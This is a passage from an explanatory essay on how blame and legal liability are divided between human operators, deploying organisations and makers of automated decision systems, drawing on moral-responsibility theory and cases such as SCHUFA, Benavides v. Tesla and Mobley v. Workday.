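Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. The technicians also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients who felt pain.

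A clinician who approves a harmful drug would resemble the pilots if the screen showed a warning among dozens of others, because the pilots also had the information they needed in a form that was hard to use. If nothing looked wrong, the clinician would resemble the technicians. The clinician may still be more likely to be blamed than the technicians were, since experiments suggest people hold a human more responsible for a team's error when the other member is an AI.

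A moral crumple zone is in one way the opposite of a responsibility gap, because someone gets too much blame instead of nobody getting any. But a gap can produce a crumple zone when people feel that somebody must answer for a harm. If they cannot identify anyone responsible earlier in the process, they may blame the operator, who is the easiest person to find.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from political debates about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control, but they had no detailed account of what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

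**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that matter to them, so its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. It gave correct answers, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system that relies on such a cue can have an excellent record and still fail the tracking condition.

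**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The person need not be present when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but we can trace the driver's responsibility back to the decision to drink.

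In the clinician case, tracking depends on the whole team. Suppose drug A is slightly more effective than drug B but causes drowsiness, and the patient drives a bus. A tool that does not factor in the patient's job cannot respond to this reason, but the team still can if the clinician asks about the patient's work and overrides the recommendation. If the clinician instead approves every recommendation, the patient's job makes no difference to the prescription, and the team fails the tracking condition even though a human signed the order.

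Tracing can fail even if everyone is well-meaning. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that the tool is unreliable for patients with kidney disease, but think that prescribing is entirely the clinician's responsibility. The clinician accepts that responsibility but has had little training and believes that the tool works for all patients. Nobody both understands the tool and accepts responsibility for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation with programmers and military commanders, and conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

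That conclusion seems too quick. The engineers knew about a danger, and their belief that someone else would deal with it is a poor excuse if they could easily have asked what clinicians had been told. They were also arguably "in the position to understand" that others would hold them responsible, which is all the tracing condition requires. The hospital may also be at fault for the lack of training. The case shows a dangerous lack of control, but several people may be to blame for it.

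Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that users should check whether a system will let them do their duty before relying on it, and that designers should not make this check unduly difficult. A clinician might therefore ask which patients the tool handles badly. If the vendor refuses to answer, some of the blame for a later mistake shifts from the clinician to the vendor.

Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is clearly culpable. The conditions also do not settle whose reasons count. A hospital might want the tool to respond to the cost of a drug, while a patient might not.

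### Foreseeing that someone will misread the output

People often react so differently to the same output that nobody could have predicted what this clinician would do. A designer might offer this as another excuse, but the designer may still have been able to foresee the harm.

Suppose a tool displays a risk score of 80, which means that the patient is at higher risk than 80% of other patients. Some clinicians will read it as an 80% chance of illness. If each clinician has a 2% chance of making this mistake, the designer cannot know who will make it, but can be almost certain that somebody in a large hospital will. A clearer label might cut the chance to 0.1%:

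| Display | Chance that a given clinician misreads it | Chance that at least one of 200 clinicians does |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 2% | 98% |
| Score with a clear label | 0.1% | 18% |

Matthias dismissed statistical predictions of this kind because knowing how often a machine performs well does not rule out an error. But moral responsibility does not normally require certainty. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street does not know which pedestrian they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone, but is still to blame if they do.

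Beckers proposes that people should minimise the probability of harm. If so, the designer of the unlabelled score cannot be excused on the grounds that individual clinicians are unpredictable, because a label would have made every clinician less likely to misread the score. A designer who never thought about how clinicians would read the score has no better excuse than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's lazy doctor.

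Designers can sometimes be excused because they could not have foreseen a mistake. They can foresee that someone will make some mistake with any product, but that doesn't make them to blame for every mistake. Blame depends on whether they could have foreseen that kind of mistake in enough detail to do something about it. A designer who tests a display with realistic users, fixes the misreadings that turn up and watches for others after release has a good excuse for a misreading that nobody had seen before, but only until reports of it arrive.

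Elish's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant illustrates the difference. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial cooling tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. A journalist who covered the accident later said that the designers had thought of everything except what would happen if the operators intervened. The designers could have foreseen that operators without a gauge would sometimes misjudge the water level, even though they could not have known which operator would do so or when.

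## How does the law divide liability between the person, the operator and the maker?

A designer who could have foreseen that clinicians would misread a score may deserve some blame for the result, but an injured patient also needs to know who must pay. Lawmakers and courts can assign liability for joint decisions in several ways. They can look beyond the person who formally decided, define each party's duties in advance, divide fault by percentage, transfer responsibility from one party to another at a set moment, or hold the maker liable even when a user was also at fault.

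### Looking past the formal decider

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

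An organisation might hope to avoid all this by having a person make the final choice. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

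The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. It also worried about a "lacuna in legal protection", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If the lender's refusal were the only decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

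Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must therefore comply with Article 22 itself. Of the four stages of a joint decision, SCHUFA carried out only the analysis, and the bank made the choice. The court treated the analysis as the decision because it left the bank so little choice.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave, so a case about a different lender could end differently. The court did not say what percentage of refusals would be enough. Like Douer and Meyer's measure, a high percentage does not show whether a loan officer studies every application or reads only the score, so a judge would need evidence of how the officer works.

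In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. For a credit score, this would explain the score but not how a loan officer would have reacted to a different score.

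### When human review counts

European data protection authorities set out a test for human review in guidelines they revised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, should consider all the relevant data, and must make more than a "token gesture". If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

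The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, partly because they had never spoken to the drivers.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

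These tests mostly concern the reviewer's position and working methods, and set no minimum rate for catching errors. A clinician with full authority, good training and the whole patient record might pass despite missing most of the machine's mistakes.

### Assigning duties in advance

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. In the clinician case, these would be the software company and the hospital. Three articles matter most for high-risk systems:

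| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events while it runs |
| 14 | Provider | The people overseeing the system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | The organisation follows the instructions, chooses overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitors the system, and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

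Under this division, neither the software company nor the hospital can leave the whole problem of misread scores to the other. The company has to design the system so that people can interpret its output correctly, and the hospital has to choose suitable overseers and support them. A hospital that allowed two minutes for a ten-minute check would have trouble showing that it had given its clinicians the necessary support.

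For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt.

None of the duties in the table applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment, now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. These products include medical devices, so the 2028 date would probably apply to the prescribing system.

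The Act relies on regulators and fines, and gives an injured patient no claim for compensation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. A patient must therefore sue under other laws, where a breach of the Act's duties could be useful evidence.

### How much the person can change

The AI Act requires "effective" oversight without specifying how the person and the machine should share the work. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, try to fill this gap with an idea from the theory of computation. They imagine a machine that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and carry on with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and the power to stop the machine does not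 count. This gives three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Real questions put to the person | Example: planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The software shows one route, which the driver can take or ignore |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The software shows several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit set beforehand | The software asks about the trip and may suggest a train or another day |

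Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should require at least endpoint action and ideally involved interaction, because the person then has more chances to spot problems and contribute knowledge. They use SCHUFA as an example of trivial monitoring that looked like endpoint action. In their account, the bank's decision was solely automated because its employee considered only the score, but the court found that SCHUFA's own score was the decision. This difference determines which company has to comply with Article 22.

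The classification describes what a person can change, not how much harm they prevent. An attentive clinician who can only stop a pump may protect patients better than a tired one who exchanges 20 messages with a chatbot. Mathematically equivalent arrangements can also differ in practice. Chiodo and colleagues note that asking someone 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to offering a single choice among 2^20 options. Nobody could manage that single choice, which has more than a million options.

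They also describe a trade-off between responsibility and explainability. In an involved interaction, the person understands more of the process and can steer it. But the person's answers change the machine's next questions, and those questions change how the person thinks about the problem, so after a failure it may be impossible to tell whose contribution caused it. With endpoint action, the person makes one visible choice, so it is easier to establish what they did, but they may have had little idea how the machine produced the options.

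Chiodo and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, but they argue this informally rather than prove it. In their model, the machine's behaviour is fixed once the person's answers are known, so an investigator with a complete record could replay the process with one answer changed. But the record would not show how the person would have answered the different questions that followed. Better logs could therefore reduce the trade-off for the machine's part of the work, but much less for the person's.

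### Dividing fault by percentage

American juries often divide fault between the parties to an accident. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the case about the Florida crash in 2019, the jury put 67% on the driver, George McGee, and 33% on Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, as Marquette University Law School explains, but the jury could still give him a share. Under Florida law, a defendant generally pays only its own share of the compensation. Using the awards reported by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), Tesla's bill works out as follows:

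```
compensation for the death       =  $59.0 million
compensation for the survivor    =  $70.0 million
total compensation               = $129.0 million

Tesla's share (33% of the total) =  $42.6 million
punitive damages                 = $200.0 million
Tesla's bill                     = $242.6 million
```

Punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, so the percentages of fault the jury assigned did not reduce them. Those percentages therefore determined less than a fifth of what Tesla owed.

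The jury did not have to explain how it arrived at 33%, but a June 2025 order letting the case go to trial shows reasoning it could have used (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom explained that an injury can have several legal causes, and that a cause need not be the main one. The victims' experts argued that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. On this view, McGee's inattention was partly caused by the design, so it could not excuse Tesla completely.

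The car's logs supported this argument. Autopilot switched itself off for the rest of a drive after repeatedly warning the driver about inattention. Tesla called this a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He could reset the system by pulling over and restarting, and on average he had it working again after two and a half minutes. When he crashed, he had already had one strikeout that day and was one warning away from another.

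One of the experts said that suspending Autopilot for a week after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that a different penalty would have changed when the strikeouts happened, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been suspended at the time of the crash. Bloom found this persuasive but still allowed the expert's opinion. She reasoned that McGee would either have paid more attention to avoid a suspension, or carried on as before and probably lost the use of Autopilot.

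No log can settle this, because it depends on how a person would have reacted to a different machine. The court required the victims only to have evidence that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the crash. But data can leave even that uncertain. In Zhou and Sun's example, the data were consistent with any probability from 0.375 to 1, so they could not show whether it was above one half. A jury in such a case has to rely on other evidence about the person, such as McGee's 23 strikeouts.

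The victims also argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. According to the law firm WSHB, they said Tesla's marketing had given drivers a false impression of safety. McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Bloom cited this testimony when she rejected Tesla's argument that he was indisputably the only substantial cause.

Tesla (2025) repeated that argument after the trial and asked the court to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's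 $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed by the country's largest business federation, makes the broader case for Tesla. It argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also argues that the verdict will discourage companies from developing features that save lives, because Tesla could have limited its liability by offering no driver assistance at all.

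The concern about incentives is reasonable, but it does not fully answer the victims' argument, because they compared Autopilot with a version that had tighter limits, not with a car that had no driver assistance. They also pointed out that General Motors already restricted where drivers could use its similar system. Tesla later introduced a week-long suspension, which Bloom thought undermined the company's claim that there was no evidence such a policy would change behaviour.

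The same split of fault can have different consequences depending on who was hurt. McGee's victims were bystanders, whereas most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred claims by people who were more than 50% at fault for their own injuries. A driver with 67% of the fault would now get nothing, but under the earlier rule they could have recovered 33% of their damages.

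Chiodo and colleagues suggest another way to set percentages when nobody can tell what caused the harm. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could show medically whose fibres had caused a worker's cancer. Britain's highest court made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Within months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma, the cancer in question, so that a victim could recover full compensation from any one of the employers. The approach would also be hard to apply to human-agent teams. Judges could measure exposure in years of employment, but there is no obvious equivalent measure for a recommendation and a prescription.

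### Switching responsibility at a set moment

McGee was supposed to supervise Autopilot the whole time, so both he and Tesla could be at fault for what happened in the same few seconds. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to prevent this overlap. Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally while nobody is monitoring it. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives.

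Some of these vehicles will need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, such as for speeding. They must still be fit to drive and remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

To hand over control, the car issues a "transition demand", which gives the user a fixed period to take the wheel. The user must be able to notice the demand and have enough time to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. With an invented period of ten seconds, a handover might go like this:

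| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | The car drives while the user reads | The company |
| 0 seconds | The car tells the user to take over | The company |
| 6 seconds | An attentive user takes the wheel | The user, from then on |
| 10 seconds | The period ends and an inattentive user is still reading | The user, who has lost the immunity |

In the last row, the company must still ensure that the car deals safely with a user who fails to respond, for instance by stopping. If the company has not done this, regulators can act against it as well.

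The fatal Uber crash in 2018 shows why the length of the handover period matters. Chiodo and colleagues report that the test car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but first warned its operator only 0.2 seconds before. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. Such a late warning could not have made the operator responsible under a British-style handover.

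But the Act would not have protected the operator either. Uber required her to watch the road and be ready to intervene throughout, so the car would not have qualified as self-driving under the Act. The same is true of McGee's car. The Act is clear about vehicles that need no supervision, but ordinary driving law still applies to people who supervise a machine and stop paying attention.

The Act does try to reduce one cause of the problem by creating offences for marketing that is likely to mislead people into thinking a vehicle can drive itself without monitoring. If such a rule had applied in Florida, Tesla's promotion of Autopilot could have been an issue before any accident happened.

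Compensation is handled separately. Under a British law from 2018, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to wait for the user and the company to settle their dispute. The insurer owes the user nothing if the accident happened wholly because the user negligently let the car drive itself when this was not appropriate.

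The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so drivers cannot rely on the immunity yet. Dividing liability at the point of handover could suit some other teams, such as a clinician and a pump that adjusts doses by itself until it sounds an alarm. It suits the choice between drug A and drug B less well, because the system and the clinician both contribute to that decision and neither takes over from the other.

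### Making the maker pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The new directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the rules into their own laws. A directive from 1985 still governs older products.

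A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court considers how the maker presented the product, what instructions came with it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and whether it can continue to learn after its release. The maker is also liable for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the prescribing system became dangerous after an update, the company could not avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe.

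The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company disproves it. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a breach of them may therefore help an injured patient.

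The directive differs most from the Florida case when someone else was also at fault, because a third party's contribution does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. On the facts of *Benavides*, a European court that found the car defective would make Tesla pay all of the victims' compensation, not 33% of it. Tesla could then try to recover some of that from the driver under national law. The court can reduce the award only if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was at fault.

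The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so someone who loses a job or a loan because of a biased score has to claim under a different law.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case of this kind. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

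Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent". According to the law firm Akin, she found it plausible that the employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling depended on Mobley's allegations about what the software did. Software that only applied an employer's criteria routinely would not have taken part in the decision in the same way.

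Lin's reasoning resembles the Court of Justice's in SCHUFA. Both courts looked past the company that formally made the final choice, and Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that Lin wanted to avoid a loophole in liability. But the courts gave different weight to how customers used the output. SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because lenders relied on it so strongly. In *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim, even though employers might have used the software in different ways. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the main question was whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, and Lin thought common evidence could answer it regardless of how much weight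 each employer gave the recommendations.

That makes sense as a way to organise a lawsuit, but differences in how employers used the scores may matter later. A biased score cannot have caused rejections by an employer that never looked at the scores, but it may explain many of the rejections by an employer that turned down everyone with a low score. Workday may yet argue that this makes the applicants' cases too different to decide together.

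No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. The judge rejected the company's argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people (HR Dive). In June 2026 she let some claims under California law go ahead (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ends (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2026).

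### When the user misreads the output

Suppose a clinician mistakes a risk score of 80, which only ranks the patient against others, for an 80% chance of illness. The clinician prescribes a drug that the patient did not need, and the drug causes an injury. Each technique treats this mistake differently:

| Technique | Effect on the clinician or hospital | Effect on the software company |
|---|---|---|
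| GDPR, Article 22 | None, if the clinician really weighed the case | It may have made the decision itself if clinicians draw strongly on its scores |
| AI Act | The hospital may have breached its duty to choose trained overseers | It may have breached its duty to make the output easy to interpret |
| Percentage of fault | Pays a share that depends on how careless the misreading was | Pays a share if the display was defective |
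| Set handover | Responsible after the deadline, even if they misread the signal | Must make the signal noticeable and allow enough time |
| EU product liability | May be liable separately for negligence | Pays the patient in full if the display was defective |

The test in the Article 22 row is whether a person made the decision, regardless of how well. A clinician who misreads a score but thinks hard about it has still exercised judgment. If the clinician instead prescribes the drug automatically whenever the score reaches 80, the company's score may count as the decision, even though the company never recommended that rule.

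*Mobley* concerns discrimination, not injury, so it would not help this patient, but a similar misunderstanding could arise in hiring. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Workday denied rejecting applicants, and Lin replied that a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire. A vendor whose customers predictably treat low scores as rejections may therefore find it hard to argue that they misunderstood its product.

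Under the two compensation rules in the table, much depends on whether the display was defective. The patient would have a strong argument that it was, because the mistake was foreseeable and a label would have cost very little. The company would have a better defence if it had labelled the score clearly and this clinician had ignored the label.

If the display was defective, the choice between the two rules affects how much the patient receives. Suppose the injury costs the patient €100,000, and a court puts 67% of the fault on the clinician and 33% on the company. If each party pays only its own share and the clinician has no insurance or money, the patient gets €33,000. Under the directive, the patient gets €100,000 from the company, which then has to pursue the clinician for the other €67,000. The directive thus shifts the risk that the clinician cannot pay from the patient to the company,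 without changing the division of fault.
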